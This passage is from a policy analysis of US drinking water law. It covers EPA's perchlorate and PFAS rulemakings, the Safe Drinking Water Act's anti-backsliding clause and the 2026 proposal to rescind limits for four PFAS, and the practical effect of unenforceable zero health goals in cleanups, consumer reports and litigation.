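Opponents could also ask whether the goal of 20 ppb includes the "adequate margin of safety" that the Act requires. EPA says that this level protects the most sensitive children against losing one IQ point, but in 2019 it associated 18 ppb with a loss of that size. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because EPA has since revised its health assessment.

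The Office of Advocacy at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which represents small businesses within the federal government, went further and called on EPA to withdraw the proposed perchlorate standards (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026). The court's decision leaves EPA little room to do that. The American Water Works Association (AWWA), which had defended the 2020 withdrawal in court, was milder in its first response to the proposal, promising comments that would encourage a rule that protects consumers and is affordable and efficient (AWWA, 2026).

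The proposal was still pending in late 2026. The consent decree requires EPA to sign a final rule by May 21, 2027, more than 16 years after the agency decided to regulate.

The ruling may make EPA more reluctant to regulate other contaminants, because it can no longer reverse a decision to regulate, though it can easily revisit a refusal. EPA says it used to assume that it could withdraw a decision if closer analysis showed smaller benefits than expected. It now wants to see a preliminary analysis of the benefits, and be more certain of them, before deciding to regulate. EPA would then do part of the work of writing a rule before the 24-month deadline starts to run. However, it still made its final decision to regulate the four other PFAS in April 2024, eleven months after the ruling.

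### The draft list of 2026

On April 2, 2026, EPA announced its *Draft Contaminant Candidate List 6* (2026), which contains 75 chemicals, nine microbes and four groups: microplastics, pharmaceuticals, PFAS and disinfection byproducts. Microplastics and pharmaceuticals are listed for the first time, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *EPA Targets Microplastics and Pharmaceuticals in Drinking Water* (2026). EPA also published health benchmarks for 374 pharmaceuticals, and the health department announced a $144 million programme focused on measuring microplastics in people.

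Listing a contaminant doesn't require any supplier to test or treat its water. EPA would first need to know how often the listed contaminants occur, and its national testing programme normally covers no more than 30 contaminants every five years. Even if EPA tested only for pharmaceuticals, it would need 13 rounds, or more than 60 years, to cover all 374. The governors of seven or more states can together add a contaminant to the programme, but that doesn't raise the limit.

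Regulating a whole group of contaminants at once would be faster, but EPA has said that the members of a group should at least share a specific health effect, a method of measurement and a treatment. Pharmaceuticals would be hard to regulate as one group under that approach because they have very different effects on the body.

### Why so few new limits?

One explanation is that EPA had already regulated the main hazards by 1996, and most of the remaining candidates are too rare to justify national rules. The nine refusals of March 2026 support this. In national testing, no water system exceeded the health reference level for four of the nine contaminants. The most widespread were microcystins, toxins from algal blooms, which exceeded the level at least once in 0.2% of systems, serving 0.06% of the population covered. By contrast, EPA expected 6% to 10% of systems to exceed one of the limits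 in its PFAS rule.

Two commenters wanted EPA to regulate all nine contaminants because each could harm health. EPA replied that potential harm meets only one of the three criteria. That answer is persuasive here because a national rule would make thousands of suppliers test for substances that almost none of them have in their water.

The less favourable explanation is that EPA has used its discretion to avoid expensive or unwelcome rules. The best evidence for this is the 2008 perchlorate decision, in which a senior official chose the result before staff had made the case for it. NRDC has objected to the criterion that leaves the final judgement to the Administrator. GAO found that EPA had no policy or guidance for interpreting any of the three criteria, which increased the risk of inconsistent decisions.

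EPA mostly justified its first 20 refusals by saying that the contaminants rarely or never occurred in public water systems. GAO also found that, for nine contaminants, EPA had relied on tests that could not detect them at the health reference level. If a chemical is a health concern at 1 ppb and the test can only detect it above 5 ppb, a negative result is weak evidence that the water is safe. EPA did not clearly disclose this weakness.

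By 2026 EPA had corrected this for the nine contaminants it refused to regulate. Laboratories could report results for each one at or below the reference level, so the recent refusals are much better supported than some of the early ones.

EPA's failure to reach a decision on some contaminants is harder to defend. GAO found that EPA had picked candidates for its first two rounds because data on them were available, although Congress had required it to pick those of greatest health concern. EPA can't make a decision without data, but it largely decides which data to collect. When it declines to regulate a contaminant, research on it tends to lose attention and funding.

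Important hazards such as PFOA and PFOS remained unregulated after 1996. EPA first ordered national testing for them in 2012, and laboratories in that round had to report only levels well above today's limits. So for years, the lack of a federal limit was poor evidence that the chemicals were harmless or rare.

A return to fixed quotas would not solve this problem, because EPA could meet a quota most easily by regulating contaminants with plenty of data, whether or not they were the most dangerous. GAO instead made 17 recommendations, including criteria for identifying the greatest health risks, better national testing and guidance on the three legal criteria. EPA agreed with two of the recommendations. The Association of Metropolitan Water Agencies, whose members might have to pay for new rules, reported at the time that a GAO official had told a Senate committee that EPA could make the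 changes without any amendment to the Act.

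## The bar on weaker standards and the PFAS rollback

Section 1412(b)(9) of the Act requires EPA to review each drinking water rule at least every six years, and any revision must maintain or increase protection of people's health. Congress added this anti-backsliding clause in 1996.

The clause protects the number in the rule only as a means of protecting people's health. Suppose the limit for a carcinogen with no threshold is 5 ppb. Raising it to 8 ppb would add to the risk, so EPA can't do it, however much money it would save. But if EPA found good evidence the chemical was harmless below 50 ppb, a limit of 8 ppb would protect people just as well as 5 ppb, and the wording seems to allow the change. In *City of Waukesha*, the D.C. Circuit accepted this kind of reading, agreeing with EPA that a revision must maintain "the level of protection the current MCL actually provides". In *Arizona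 v. EPA* (2023), the same court wrote that revised rules "may increase but not decrease health protections".

Raising a health goal doesn't by itself make anyone's water less safe, so the Act's bar on weaker standards didn't stop EPA from replacing chloroform's goal of zero with a higher one.

By the end of the fourth round in 2024, the six-year reviews had not lowered the numeric limit for any chemical. In theory they should lower many limits over time, since those for benzene and several other carcinogens still reflect what laboratories could measure in 1987. EPA came closest to lowering a limit in the second round, when it chose the solvents trichloroethylene and tetrachloroethylene for revision, partly because laboratories could by then measure them reliably below 5 ppb, but both limits are still 5 ppb. Arsenic's limit did fall, but only because Congress ordered a new one.

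So the clause has mostly kept limits unchanged. Its hardest test began in 2025, when EPA set out to remove limits it had issued a year earlier.

### The other four PFAS

The April 2024 rule is best known for its limits of 4.0 ppt for PFOA and PFOS, but it also covered four related chemicals: PFHxS, PFNA, HFPO-DA (usually called GenX) and PFBS. It limited the first three to 10 ppt each. For mixtures of two or more of the four, EPA used a "hazard index". A supplier divides the level of each chemical by the level EPA considers safe (10 ppt for the first three and 2,000 ppt for PFBS), then adds up the results. The total may not exceed 1.

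Suppose a town's water contains 8 ppt of PFHxS and 8 ppt of PFNA. Each is below its own limit, but the index is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so the town would break the rule. EPA rounds the index to one significant figure, so 1.4 would pass.

EPA expected the whole rule, including the limits for PFOA and PFOS, to prevent 9,614 deaths and 29,858 illnesses over the following decades (Vargas 2026, *EPA's Proposal to Remove Drinking Water Standards for Four PFAS Could Slow Future SDWA Rulemakings*). The water associations, Chemours and the National Association of Manufacturers challenged the rule in lawsuits that became a single case, *American Water Works Association v. EPA*.

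### From the court to a new rule

The court paused the case in February 2025 so that the new Trump administration could reconsider the rule. On May 14, EPA announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS, give suppliers two more years to meet them, and rescind the other limits. The case resumed in July.

EPA first tried to remove the four chemicals' limits through the court, asking the judges on September 11, 2025 to strike them down immediately because the agency had broken the Act's procedure when it adopted them. This route would avoid the anti-backsliding clause, because the agency isn't revising a rule when a court cancels it as unlawful.

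The water suppliers supported the request, according to NRDC's *American Water Works Association et al. v. EPA*, and so did the chemical makers. NRDC and community groups, who had joined the case to defend the rule, opposed it.

In January 2026, the court denied EPA's bid to drop four PFAS drinking water limits. The three judges didn't say who was right, but wrote that the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action", meaning a decision without full briefing and argument. The Environmental and Energy Law Program dates the order to January 12, but Snider (2026), in *Appeals court rebuffs EPA's bid to pull back PFAS drinking water limits*, and Bloomberg Law's *Court Denies EPA Bid to Drop Four PFAS Drinking Water Limits* (2026) both reported on January 22 that the order came on Wednesday, January 21.

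EPA then asked the court to split off the claims about the four chemicals and put them on hold while the agency wrote a new rule. The court refused that too, on March 19, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild.

On May 18, EPA announced two proposals. One would rescind the limits for the four chemicals, along with their health goals and the decisions to regulate them. The other would extend the deadline for PFOA and PFOS. EPA held a public hearing in July and planned to finish the rescission in 2026.

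The D.C. Circuit heard the case on September 18. No ruling had appeared by early December, and NRDC's *What to Expect in Key EPA Cases on PFAS and Lead in Drinking Water* predicts a ruling six to twelve months after the argument, between March and September 2027. If EPA finishes the rescission first, the judges may have no reason to rule on the four chemicals, and opponents would have to file a new lawsuit against the rescission.

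### One round of comments or two

EPA bases the rescission entirely on the order of the steps it took in 2023 and 2024. The table lists the dates of those steps, as given in EPA's *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026).

| Step | PFOA and PFOS | The other four PFAS |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary decision to regulate | March 2020 | March 2023 |
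| Final decision to regulate | March 2021 | April 2024 |
| Proposed limits | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| Final limits | April 2024 | April 2024 |

EPA took public comment on whether to regulate PFOA and PFOS before it took comment on their limits, but for the other four PFAS it asked about both at once.

The Act allows EPA to publish a proposed rule "concurrent with the determination to regulate". In 2024 EPA took this to mean the preliminary determination, and under that reading one round of comments was enough. It now thinks the words can mean only the final determination, and that it should have finished deciding whether to regulate before it proposed any limits.

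The phrase "determination to regulate" appears twice in the same sentence of the Act. In the first use, the determination starts the 24-month deadline for proposing a rule, and the phrase plainly means the final decision. EPA argues that the second use, a few words later, must mean the same thing. Elsewhere, Congress called the earlier stage a "preliminary determination" or just a "determination".

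EPA answered this in 2024 by arguing that nothing else in the Act prevents it from proposing a rule on the day it makes a final decision, so Congress had no need to write the sentence if that is all it permits. EPA now replies that the sentence sets both the earliest date for a proposal, which is the day of the final decision, and the latest, which is 24 months after it.

EPA's new reading of the phrase is the more natural one, but its account of the window is strained. Congress wrote that EPA "may" publish the proposal at the same time as the decision, which is an odd way to forbid publishing it earlier. As in the lead case, the judges must choose the best reading themselves, so EPA's change of position shouldn't carry much weight.

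The two sides also disagree about what the public lost by having a single round of comment. The chemical makers argued that EPA might not have adopted the limits if it had followed the procedure and heard more comments, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA's Effort to Pull Back PFAS Limits Spurs Statutory Tug of War*. They have a point, since EPA proposed only the hazard index in March 2023 and added the separate 10 ppt limits in the final rule. But Vargas notes that EPA defended the single round in 2024 partly by arguing that people could better judge the decision to regulate if they could see the proposed limits.

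### Can an unlawful rule be rescinded?

Even if the procedure was unlawful, EPA has to explain why the anti-backsliding clause doesn't stop it from removing the limits itself. It argues that the clause applies only to a "revision" that follows a "review" of a lawful rule. A court can cancel an unlawful rule without triggering the clause, and EPA says an agency that discovers its own mistake should be able to do the same.

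The chemical makers agree that the clause doesn't protect an unlawful rule. The community groups say that a procedural error can't justify cancelling the standards, and called EPA's request to the court "an end run" around the Act's ban on reversing protections. NRDC argues that a rule in effect remains valid until a court finds it unlawful.

The comparison with a court is the weak part of EPA's argument. A court that strikes down a rule has heard both sides and has no stake in the policy, whereas an agency whose leaders dislike a rule has a motive to find a legal flaw in it. Drinking water rules are long and complicated enough that a determined lawyer could probably find a flaw in most of them. Judges could still review the agency's conclusion afterwards, which reduces the danger, but opponents of the rollback would have to sue, and the limits might be gone in the meantime.

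Still, NRDC overstates its case when it says EPA legally "cannot" repeal or weaken a standard. If the court rules the 2024 procedure unlawful, it would be strange for the clause to require EPA to keep a rule that Congress never authorised. If the court upholds the procedure, EPA loses the only reason it has given for the rescission. The dispute therefore depends mostly on how the judges read "determination to regulate".

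In *NRDC v. Regan*, the perchlorate case, the D.C. Circuit held that EPA can't withdraw a decision to regulate, which is a separate problem for the PFAS rollback. EPA replies that it tried to withdraw the perchlorate decision because of new scientific information, whereas the PFAS decisions were themselves unlawful.

It isn't obvious that EPA's four decisions were procedurally flawed. For each, EPA announced a preliminary decision, took comments and then made a final decision, which is the order it now says the Act requires. On its new reading, it only proposed the limits too early. Vargas expects opponents to argue that EPA should have considered removing only the limits. They could cite the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling on the DACA immigration programme, which faulted the government for ending the whole programme without considering whether to keep part of it.

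EPA has a duty to regulate the four chemicals only if its decisions to regulate them stand. If they do, it must propose new limits, and its 24-month deadline for doing so passed in April 2026.

### A limit that nobody has had to meet

EPA also argues that even if the clause applies, the rescission maintains the protection people have, because suppliers do not have to meet the limits until 2029. It relies on the phrase from *Waukesha* about the protection a limit "actually provides", and concludes that a limit not yet in force provides none.

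The phrase comes from a dispute about radium limits that had been in force since the 1970s, so the court had no reason to consider a limit that had not yet taken effect. EPA's reasoning would also let a new president cancel any limit issued in the last three years of the previous president's four-year term, because suppliers normally get at least three years to comply. The clause would then protect old limits, which few people are trying to repeal, but not most new ones.

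EPA's economic analysis is hard to reconcile with its legal argument. To estimate the rescission's savings, EPA compares a future without the four limits to one with them, and it reports the health benefits that people would forgo. But when it interprets the clause, it compares the rescission with having no rule at all and finds no loss. An economic forecast and a legal test can use different baselines, but if people will forgo health benefits after 2029, it is hard to say that their protection has been maintained.

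### What the rescission would save

EPA estimates that the rescission would save $11.6 million a year and give up $6.7 million a year in health benefits, in 2022 dollars. The proposal removes the limits for four of the rule's six chemicals, but the saving is less than 1% of the whole rule's $1.549 billion annual cost.

It is so small because PFHxS usually occurs together with PFOA and PFOS, and the same treatment can remove all three. EPA expected 212 water systems to treat for PFHxS as well as PFOA or PFOS, and only three to treat for PFHxS alone, so most of the affected systems will have to install treatment anyway.

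Both estimates leave a lot out:

- EPA lacked good enough data on where PFNA, GenX and PFBS occur to include them in its main cost estimate. A rougher calculation suggests that removing their limits could save another $82 million a year, though EPA warns that this may be too high.
- The $6.7 million in lost benefits comes entirely from PFOA and PFOS, which systems treating for PFHxS would also have removed. EPA put no dollar value on removing any of the four chemicals themselves, although it links them to harm to the liver, thyroid, immune system and child development.

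The counted savings exceed the counted losses by about $5 million a year, but this is weak evidence that the rescission is worthwhile, because the analysis counts the main health benefits of the four limits as zero. EPA doesn't rely on the comparison. It says that it has not reassessed the science and did not ask for comments on the health risks. It also maintains that the Act requires it to publish a cost-benefit analysis when it sets a limit, not when it removes one, and that it did this analysis only because a presidential order required it.

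### Two more years for PFOA and PFOS

EPA is still defending the limits for PFOA and PFOS in court. Its second proposal would give suppliers until 2031 to meet them, two years longer than the 2024 rule allows.

The 2024 rule gave suppliers the full five years that the Act's usual timetable allows. A 2031 deadline would come seven years after the rule, so EPA needs support for it elsewhere in the Act. The Act's exemptions postpone compliance only for particular systems.

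A delay also raises the question of what the anti-backsliding clause protects. The limit stays the same, but people in a town with 9 ppt of PFOA in its water could keep drinking that water for two more years. EPA argues that the limits for the other four chemicals offer no protection until their deadlines arrive. If that reasoning holds, EPA could postpone a deadline repeatedly without breaking the clause.

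In February 2026 the water suppliers made a milder request than repeal. They urged the court to send the rule back to EPA but leave it in force in the meantime, to avoid disrupting their compliance work, according to WaterWorld's *Water sector weighs in on legal challenge to EPA PFAS rule* (2026). Suppliers who have started designing treatment plants have reason to fear a rule that keeps changing, even if they think it is too strict.

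### Does a one-way rule make EPA slower?

An agency that can't undo a mistake has a reason to wait until it is more certain. Suppose EPA is considering a limit with a 70% chance of a net benefit of $10 million a year and a 30% chance of a net loss of $15 million a year. EPA will find out which after five years. The table shows the expected net benefit over 30 years, without discounting.

| What EPA does | Expected net benefit |
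|---|---|
| Acts now and can repeal the limit later | $187.5 million |
| Waits five years and acts only if the limit is worthwhile | $175 million |
| Acts now and can never repeal the limit | $75 million |

EPA does best to set the limit now if it can repeal it later. If it can't, it does better to wait, and people go five years without a limit that would probably have helped them.

The real effect is likely to be smaller. Much of the cost of a drinking water limit goes into building treatment plants, and repealing the limit doesn't get that money back, so mistakes about cost are hard to undo with or without the clause. If EPA instead finds that it overestimated the danger, the *Waukesha* reading may let it raise the limit anyway. The clause could also speed up some rules, because an administration that expects a hostile successor has more reason to finish a rule that the successor can't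 weaken.

The small number of contaminants EPA has added since 1996 is poor evidence against the clause, because the 1996 law that created it also made other changes that could explain the slower pace, such as ending the quota for new rules. It is also unclear whether the clause explains why the six-year reviews have not lowered limits. EPA may hesitate to tighten a limit that it could never loosen again, but it also has to justify the costs of each revision and has many other rules to write.

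The best evidence comes from the perchlorate ruling, which created a similar one-way rule for decisions to regulate. The ruling led EPA to want more analysis before making such a decision, as the theory predicts. This shows what EPA intends to do, but it doesn't yet show how many limits the agency will delay or abandon.

The new requirement for two rounds of comments would probably slow EPA more predictably than the clause does. The single round for the four PFAS took 13 months from proposal to final limits. For PFOA and PFOS, the preliminary and final decisions to regulate were a year apart. Two rounds would have taken about 25 months if EPA had proposed limits on the day of the final decision and then needed another 13 months to finish them. Vargas adds that opponents could sue twice, over the decision to regulate and then over the limits, although the Act expressly provides for lawsuits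 only over a decision not to regulate.

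## What unenforceable zero goals do in practice

When a chemical has both a zero goal and a numeric limit, it is easy to credit the goal with something the limit achieved. One way to separate their effects is to imagine that EPA raises the health goal for benzene from zero to 0.15 ppb, a level with an estimated lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. Anything that would stay the same after that change does not depend on the goal being zero.

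The limit would probably have been the same with a goal of 0.15 ppb, because it reflects what laboratories could measure in 1987, and 0.15 ppb was as unattainable as zero. But if the goal had been 15 ppb, which corresponds to a risk of one in 10,000 on the same estimate, EPA would have had no reason to require 5 ppb.

The goal also determines which way the limit should move later. With a goal of zero, every improvement in treatment or measurement is a reason to tighten the limit, but by 2024 EPA's six-year reviews had not lowered the limit for any chemical. The goal has a clearer effect on new limits. When manufacturers asked EPA to consider looser limits for PFOA and PFOS, the agency could answer that the limits had to be closer to the goal, though it could have given the same answer if the goal had been 1 ppt.

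### California's small positive goals

California's "public health goals" for drinking water provide a real version of this comparison. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment has set them since 1996, and they are also unenforceable and ignore cost. For a carcinogen with no known threshold, the office normally chooses the level at which the estimated lifetime cancer risk is one in a million. The last column below estimates the risk at the federal limit, assuming that risk rises in a straight line with concentration.

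| Contaminant | Federal goal | California goal | Federal limit | Extra cancers per million people at the federal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | Zero | 0.15 ppb | 5 ppb | About 33 |
| Vinyl chloride | Zero | 0.05 ppb | 2 ppb | 40 |
| Trichloroethylene | Zero | 1.7 ppb | 5 ppb | About 3 |
| PFOA | Zero | 0.007 ppt | 4 ppt | About 570 |
| PFOS | Zero | 1 ppt | 4 ppt | 4 |

PFOA and PFOS have identical federal goals and limits, but California estimates that the risk at the limit is more than 100 times higher for PFOA. A customer can't see this difference in a table that lists both goals as zero. California's goals depend on risk estimates that can be far off at low doses. They also require the state to accept a risk of one cancer in a million as a goal, which EPA refused to do in 1985.

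California requires its drinking water limits to be as close as feasible to its public health goals. Its limit for benzene is 1 ppb, a fifth of the federal limit, but the state adopted it in 1989, before it had public health goals, so the goals don't explain the stricter limit. Because of the goals, a water system with more than 10,000 connections must report every three years which contaminants exceeded them, what risk those levels pose and how much it would cost to remove the contaminants. The system must also hold a public hearing, but it doesn't have to treat the water.

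### Cleaning up contaminated sites

Federal law makes drinking water goals binding only through the Superfund law of 1980, which makes companies pay to clean up hazardous waste they helped create. Congress amended that law in 1986 to require that cleanups meet the Safe Drinking Water Act's health goals where those goals are "relevant and appropriate under the circumstances".

In 1990, EPA decided that a goal of zero is never "relevant and appropriate" for cleanups. Its regulation, still in force according to the online Code of Federal Regulations, requires cleanups of actual or potential drinking water to meet the enforceable limit when the goal is zero. Several states challenged this in the D.C. Circuit's *State of Ohio v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1993). EPA argued that nobody can prove water contains none of a chemical, since a reading of zero may only mean that the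 instrument isn't sensitive enough. The states suggested using the lowest detectable level instead. The court agreed that EPA could do that but found nothing in the law that required it.

If EPA raised the goal for benzene from zero to 0.15 ppb, the goal could become binding on Superfund cleanups, and companies might have to reach 0.15 ppb instead of the current limit of 5 ppb. EPA could avoid this by finding the goal inappropriate at a particular site. For cleanups, then, a goal of zero is weaker than a very small positive goal. But positive goals for organic chemicals nearly always equal the limit, so requiring cleanups to meet them rarely makes the cleanups stricter.

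Companies nevertheless persuaded judges that zero goals could cost them money. To bring a case in federal court, a challenger must show that the rule is likely to harm it. In *International Fabricare*, the dry cleaners pointed out that they already faced lawsuits over cleanup costs for perchloroethylene, a cleaning solvent. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that a lower goal meant a more extensive and expensive cleanup. Its discussion of the dry cleaners' right to sue did not mention the 1990 regulation, under which the solvent's limit of 5 ppb would apply to cleanups. The dry cleaners could still have gained under that regulation, because if they had persuaded EPA that 20 ppb was safe, both the goal and the limit could have risen to 20 ppb, making cleanups cheaper.

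In the chloroform case, EPA cited the regulation to argue that the zero goal could not affect cleanup costs, because the limit for total trihalomethanes would apply. The court rejected this argument in an opinion reproduced by the Environmental Law Reporter, because EPA had not followed that practice itself. At the Stringfellow waste site, EPA had refused to use the limit, then 100 ppb, because it was a compromise between the risks of chlorination and its benefits in killing microbes. EPA had instead chosen a chloroform target of 6 ppb, which it associated with a cancer risk of one in a million.

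EPA chose the 6 ppb target in September 1990, almost four years before it proposed a goal of zero for chloroform, so the zero goal did not cause the target. Both numbers came from the assumption that chloroform has no safe dose. The companies were still right to worry, because a goal of 70 or 300 ppb would have made it much harder for EPA to demand 6 ppb at the next site.

For PFAS, the enforceable limits are likely to matter most. According to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's *EPA Finalizes Landmark Rule Setting Stringent New Limits for Six PFAS*, the limits for PFOA and PFOS could become the cleanup levels at Superfund sites because the goals for both chemicals are zero. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit also upheld EPA's decision to list the two chemicals as hazardous substances under the Superfund law (Pollard 2026, *Environmental Notes*). A company may therefore have to clean groundwater to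 4 ppt.

### What customers make of the numbers

The annual water quality report is where most people could come across a zero goal. The best evidence that these reports change anything is *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022), which used records from more than 46,000 community systems between 1990 and 2001. From 1998, systems serving more than 500 people had to publish their reports and larger ones had to mail them, while the smallest only had to supply a copy on request. Baker and colleagues matched similar systems on either side of these thresholds and compared how their violations changed. Disclosure reduced health-based violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted at least four years.

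Bennear and Olmstead's *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), an earlier study of 517 water systems in Massachusetts, found that larger utilities required to mail their reports cut total violations by 30% to 44%.

These effects are large, but they are effects on violations of limits, treatment requirements and, in Massachusetts, other rules. A system that reduced its benzene from 4 ppb to 1 ppb would not show up in the results, because it complied both before and after. The goal is also only one item in the reports, so the studies can't show that printing a goal of zero made any difference.

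Public pressure does not seem to explain the improvement either, since Baker and colleagues found no difference in the response according to customers' incomes, race or politics. They think suppliers more likely learned something from compiling the reports and improved their operations. They found no sign that suppliers had reduced microbial violations by adding so much disinfectant that byproduct violations rose. They could not check whether some suppliers had timed or placed their samples to avoid finding violations, a practice researchers had seen in Massachusetts.

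Only one experiment in this literature tested zero goals directly. In *Utility Customers' Views of the Consumer Confidence Report of Drinking Water Quality*, Johnson (2000) mailed customers of a New Jersey utility one of eight invented tables, each showing two contaminants. Of those who saw a positive goal, 44% said they would actively work to get their water cleaned up, compared with 24% of those who saw a zero goal.

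The experiment provides little evidence about how zero goals affect people, and it doesn't show that they make people complacent. All the tables with positive goals showed a violation of the limit, while three of the five with zero goals did not, so the people who saw zero may have been calmer simply because their water looked better. Only 28% of the sample replied, and Johnson's later summary contradicts the original article on whether people who saw a zero goal were better or worse at spotting violations.

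When a violation appeared only as numbers in the tables, 32% of respondents recognised it. Even with a paragraph headed "Notice of Violation", 63% did. People who overlook the difference between a measured level and a legal limit are unlikely to learn much from a second benchmark.

Many people don't read the reports, or soon forget them. *Public Reactions to Annual Reports on Drinking Water Quality* (Johnson, 2003) summarised several New Jersey surveys. Three or four months after a utility had mailed its report, only 26% to 30% of respondents remembered receiving one. Among people asked about an actual report, 55% to 61% said it had not changed their opinion of the water, and far more said their opinion had improved than worsened. When one experiment left out the table of results, trust fell and concern rose, so people seem to want the numbers even if they struggle to interpret them.

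More recent evidence is limited. *Utility Approaches to Evaluating the Effectiveness of Consumer Confidence Reports* (2019), a survey of suppliers, found that few had directly tested whether customers understood the reports or changed their views after reading them. The AWWA described a study of Des Moines customers in which many participants had never seen the report. Renters may not receive it if their landlord pays the water bill.

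### Lawsuits and campaigns

A water supplier that wants a polluter to pay for treatment has to show that the pollution injured it. The supplier can use the health goal to argue that the injury starts far below the limit. The Suffolk County Water Authority, which serves more than a million people on Long Island, made this argument against Dow Chemical and other companies over perchloroethylene in its wells. It cited its own studies and EPA's goal of zero to argue that any amount could harm health. The companies replied that a well with contamination below the limit had suffered no injury.

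Pines (2012), in *Suffolk County Water Auth. v Dow Chem. Co*, refused to dismiss the claims for wells with contamination below the limit. The water authority said it had spent money monitoring and treating those wells, and whether that amounted to an injury was a question of fact. Making the limit decisive would have let a regulation for water suppliers override the ordinary law on harm to property. The judge did not, however, rule that an injury begins at the goal.

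On appeal, the authority kept its right to sue but lost because it had waited too long, according to New York Appellate Digest's *County Water Authority Had Standing to Bring Action* (2014). The zero goal may both help and hurt the authority's case, because if the injury begins when a chemical first appears, the three-year deadline for suing can begin then too. The authority had first found contamination in 151 of the 159 disputed wells more than three years before it sued.

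The ruling relied partly on an earlier case about MTBE, a petrol additive that has neither a federal goal nor a federal limit. Water suppliers can evidently bring claims over low levels of contamination without a zero goal, so the goal is at most useful supporting evidence.

Wedeking (2012), a lawyer who had represented a defendant in the MTBE litigation, argues in *Maximum Contaminant Levels and Environmental Injuries* that courts should use the limit to decide whether water has been injured. Otherwise, he argues, a single molecule might count as an injury, and juries would have to settle questions of toxicology. He is right that nearly all water contains traces of something. But the limit is a poor measure of harm when it depends on laboratory equipment. A well with 3 ppb of a carcinogen could become "injured" after EPA tightened the limit, with no change in the water or the health risk.

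Hopkins (2026), the Suffolk authority's former chief lawyer, takes the opposite view in *A New Path to Achieving Health-Based Drinking Water Standards*. He wants courts to measure damages relative to the health goal and suppliers to treat their water as close to it as they can. He reports that the authority runs about 200 carbon filter systems that regularly bring carcinogens down to around the detection limit, and that customers at public meetings supported an $80 annual charge for treating emerging contaminants. This is the best example of a supplier treating water towards a zero goal that the law doesn't require it to meet. However, Hopkins helped run the programme and now works as an expert witness, and people who attend meetings may not be typical customers.

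Hopkins also says he has met few, if any, investor-owned utilities that propose to do the same, even though regulators let them earn a return on what they build. In a worked example, he compares a $20 million plant that meets the limit with a $200 million plant that aims for the goal. He estimates that the second plant would cost customers an additional $135 million over 30 years, after payments from polluters. This estimate leaves out the utility's profit, which customers also pay through their bills. Including profit, based on his own figures, raises the additional cost to $621 million. For each of 35,000 households, that is about $49 a month instead of $11.

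He reads the PFAS settlements, worth more than $13 billion, as support for treating water to zero. But settlements don't set legal rules, and 3M and DuPont agreed to the largest ones in 2023, before EPA finalized the zero goals. In a companion article, *MCLGs in Water Contamination Litigation* (2026), he complains that regulators and litigants overlook the goals, which suggests that the goals have had modest influence in court so far.

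Campaigners cannot express contamination as a multiple of a zero goal. EWG's tap water database shows contaminant levels as multiples of a health guideline, and for many carcinogens it uses California's goals. A benzene level of 3 ppb is 20 times California's goal, but campaigners can say only that it exceeds the federal goal of zero, as any detectable level does.

### Theories of goals that nobody can reach

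Legal scholars were sceptical of such goals before EPA adopted its first zero goal. In *Implementing Federal Environmental Policies* (1978), James Henderson and Richard Pearson examined what they called aspirational commands, which tell people to strive for something instead of specifying what they must do. They argued that these commands work poorly when recipients don't share the aim, because a court can't easily tell a genuine effort from a pretended one.

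The Safe Drinking Water Act mostly avoids this problem for water suppliers, because they must meet numeric limits. The problem remains for EPA, because a judge would find it hard to tell whether the agency sincerely tried to get closer to zero in a six-year review that left every limit unchanged.

John Dwyer's *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990) describes a different danger, which is that an agency may regulate very little when its goal is too strict to apply literally. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required an "ample margin of safety" for hazardous air pollutants without mentioning cost. Dwyer argued that legislators could take credit for promising complete safety while leaving EPA to deal with the consequences. For a carcinogen with no safe threshold, a literal reading might have closed whole industries. EPA responded by setting standards for only seven pollutants in 20 years.

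Dwyer's argument is a good reason to keep a zero goal separate from the binding rule. EPA could regulate vinyl chloride in water without having to eliminate it. But EPA has also been slow to regulate drinking water, even though the zero goals there are unenforceable, so a separate goal doesn't guarantee that the agency will act.

Congress has sometimes made zero binding. The Delaney Clause in federal food law bans colour additives that cause cancer in people or animals. The D.C. Circuit recalled in *Ohio* that it had refused to allow an exception for trivial risks because the clause's wording was absolute. A manufacturer can comply by leaving out the dye, but a town can't stop supplying water.

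In *When Is a Goal Rational?* (2005), the philosophers Karin Edvardsson and Sven Ove Hansson defend some unreachable goals. They start from the idea that people set goals to guide and motivate action. A good goal should therefore be precise and motivating, and people should be able to get closer to it and tell how near they are, even if they can never fully reach it.

Judged this way, a zero goal for benzene does fairly well on the first three counts. It sets a precise level, although it has no date. Nobody can prove that the water contains no benzene, but a laboratory can show that the level has fallen from 4 ppb to 1 ppb, and treatment can bring it closer to zero. The goal does worse on motivation. Few customers remember the report, suppliers face no penalty for stopping at the limit, and EPA has rarely acted on its duty to move the limit closer to zero. Still, Suffolk County shows that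 a zero goal can motivate a supplier that already wants to do more.

### Zero discharge and zero road deaths

The Clean Water Act of 1972 set a national goal of eliminating discharges of pollutants into navigable waters by 1985. The country missed the goal and is still far from it, but rivers improved. In *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality* (2019), the economists David Keiser and Joseph Shapiro analysed 50 million pollution readings and found that the share of waters safe for fishing rose by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. They traced part of the improvement to federal grants for sewage treatment plants. The law also required factories and sewage plants to have permits with enforceable limits. The grants and permits could have worked without a goal of zero, though the goal may have helped win support for them.

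Sweden's Vision Zero, which its parliament adopted in 1997, is a more promising example. Its long-term aim is for nobody to be killed or seriously injured in traffic. Under the policy, the people who design and run the roads share responsibility for deaths with drivers. Engineers therefore put barriers between opposing lanes and redesigned junctions so that a mistake would be less likely to kill.

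Sweden's road deaths fell by 62%, from 541 in 1997 to 204 in 2020, although the pandemic reduced traffic in 2020. It is hard to credit Vision Zero with the whole decline, because deaths had already fallen by 30% between 1990 and 1997, and they fell by only 13%, to 471, in the first ten years of the policy. Sweden missed its interim target of 270. Between 1997 and 2010, road deaths fell by 51% in Sweden and by 49% in Great Britain, which had a numerical target for reducing casualties but no national goal of zero.

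Sweden's engineers at least had a new way of designing roads and interim targets that showed when they were falling behind, whereas EPA has no timetable for lowering its benzene limit from 5 ppb toward zero.

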